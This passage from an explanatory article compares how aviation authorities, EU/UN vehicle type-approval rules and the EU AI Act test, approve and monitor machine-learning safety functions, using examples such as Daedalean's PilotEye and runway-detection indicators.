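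Part of the likely case for approving PilotEye is public. According to AOPA, the networks are fixed, and Daedalean collected its data on flights over different regions. The detector works alongside existing warning systems, and Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Vertical that the system already combines the camera with radio signals that other aircraft broadcast. If a pilot still watches for traffic herself and PilotEye misses a glider, she is therefore about as safe as she would have been without it.

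AOPA's article gives no detection rate, no count of test flights and no limit that the detector has to meet. It does say that the detector performs worse as visibility falls, so an overall detection rate would depend heavily on the weather during the tests. Close encounters with gliders that broadcast no signal are rare, so Daedalean would presumably have to stage many of them. The authorities then have to decide how well the staged encounters represent real ones, which outsiders can't check.

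Destinus, a Dutch maker of unmanned aircraft, bought Daedalean in January for 180 million Swiss francs (Destinus, 2026). It promises to continue Daedalean's civil work but also wants to speed up AI for defence.

### Tests, audits and reports for automated cars

In Europe, a new car design needs type approval, which allows the manufacturer to sell every vehicle built to that design. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. UN Regulation 157 covers a narrower function that keeps a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads.

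The EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit. No approval authority could check this by driving, because 100 cars running day and night would need about 34 years without a death to support the limit with 95% confidence. The regulation therefore combines several kinds of evidence, each far too weak alone.

Auditors examine the manufacturer's existing hazard analysis, choice of scenarios and test results, and how it manages safety. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it has to show that the simulator is credible for that purpose. Most of the evidence about rare events has to come from the audit, because the authority runs far too few tests of its own to provide it.

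On the test track, the authority or a technical service working for it puts the vehicle through selected scenarios, such as another car cutting in. Fifty passes with no failures would support only the claim that the vehicle fails at most about 6% of such tests, and only if the testers had chosen the tests at random. But the tests can expose a vehicle that doesn't behave as its documents describe. Under UN Regulation 157, the technical service chooses the exact test parameters, so a manufacturer that tunes the car to a single speed and distance risks failing. For some situations, the regulation compares the system with a competent and careful human driver, which is one possible basis for calling a function good enough.

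Tests on public roads add unscripted traffic. They help find awkward behaviour, such as the unexpected stops at roundabouts that Liu and colleagues found in Autoware. But a few days of driving will rarely include a serious emergency, and testers can't reproduce the situations they encounter.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems to the authority. Only this monitoring can eventually cover millions of hours of real use. It depends on honest and complete reports, which California's authorities believed Cruise had not given them. It is also less developed than the tests. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes safety assessment in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The page presents CERTAIN, an EU-funded project building a system to collect and report data for this assessment,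 partly because periodic vehicle inspections were not designed for automated driving.

The UN's working party on automated vehicles has developed the same combination into a general method for automated driving. The method assigns scenarios from a catalogue to simulation, track tests or road tests, with an audit before approval and monitoring afterwards. A scenario can be tested in more than one of these ways. If a car avoids a collision in a thousand simulations of another vehicle cutting in front of it, but hits the target vehicle on the track, the authority has learned that the simulation is wrong and has to reconsider every other result that depends on it.

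### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers many industries, and its main technical requirements apply to high-risk systems. Aircraft and cars largely stay under their own laws, but under Article 108 of the Act, the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which is why EASA made its proposal. The Act can apply directly to other critical systems.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Nessler and colleagues had tried to persuade the EU to define representativeness through random samples from a precisely described application. The Act contains no such definition, so a set of hand-picked cases might satisfy one assessor but not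 another.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, where robustness means that the system should cope with errors and disturbances. The provider, usually the developer or the company that sells the system under its name, must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics it used. The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate. A company could state the overall accuracy of a system that inspects welds without revealing how many faulty welds it misses.

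Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems' compliance for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A maker of a controller for a gas network could therefore declare compliance without any independent organisation testing the controller, even though a failure could injure people. If a system is part of a product that already needs an outside check under certain other EU laws, that check also covers the AI requirements.

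The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows one can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, and doesn't have to interpret the requirement itself. Fresz and colleagues found that German companies were eager for these standards, although some doubted they would be practical. Slow progress on the standards was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

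The delay gives companies more time, but it won't by itself settle what "sufficiently representative" means for a weld inspector. A standard for all industries can require a written definition of the conditions of use and a justified sample, but someone who knows the factory still has to decide whether that sample should include the night shift.

### Updates and problems in service

The regimes differ in how they treat representative cases, and also in what a manufacturer has to do when the function changes:

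| Regime | What counts as representative | Who runs the tests | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Data that cover the ODD and reflect its use | The applicant, under EASA's review | The applicant analyses the impact and redoes the affected work |
| FAA | Evidence agreed for each project | The applicant, under the FAA's review | The first approvals cover fixed models, so a new model needs new evidence |
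| EU and UN vehicle rules | Scenarios suited to the ODD | The manufacturer, with further tests by a technical service | The authority decides whether a relevant change needs more tests |
| AI Act | Data "sufficiently representative" of the intended purpose | Usually the provider | A substantial modification needs a new assessment |

None of the authorities simply accepts an old test result for a new network, but it is difficult to decide which changes matter. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA requires an impact analysis even if only the computer or the development tools change, because the same network can give slightly different answers on different hardware. Engineers can often trace a change in conventional software and show which functions it affects. Retraining may change any of the network's answers, so an impact analysis will usually show that the whole performance test has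 to be repeated.

Vehicle makers want to update their software much more often than aircraft makers do. UN Regulation 156 requires them to have a system for managing software updates that identifies which ones affect an approved function. They must go back to the approval authority before installing those updates. For example, a manufacturer could release a corrected map symbol at once, but should take a retrained pedestrian detector to the authority first.

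Under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider described them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This exception may work for a narrow adjustment, such as adapting a camera to the brightness of a particular factory. A provider would probably find it much harder to describe in advance what another round of training will do to a large network. Daedalean avoids this problem in PilotEye by keeping the networks fixed in flight, and AOPA reports that the company tests each update before mechanics install it on the ground.

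Even an unchanged function can perform worse in service than it did in testing. Adler and Klaes propose attaching safety performance indicators to the claims and assumptions in an assurance case. These indicators are measured in service to check whether each claim still holds. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, uses the same idea. For the runway finder, one indicator could be the share of approaches in low visibility, and another could be the number of wrong positions.

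Suppose airlines fly 50,000 approaches with the function in its first year. If it is wrong on one approach in 10,000, they should expect about five wrong positions. At that error rate, there would be only about a 0.5% chance of twelve or more, so that many would be good reason to suspend the approval or restrict the function to clear weather. The airlines would have to record the pictures as well as the outputs so that someone could later establish where the runway really was. EASA asks for such recordings in its guidance.

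The indicator for wrong positions would miss cases that neither the crew nor the independent check noticed. Testers can look for these by reviewing a random sample of ordinary approaches, including some with no reported problem. If 15% of the sampled approaches were in low visibility instead of 5%, the authority can act before any accident by asking the maker to recalculate the failure rate and show that the function still meets the limit its approval depended on.
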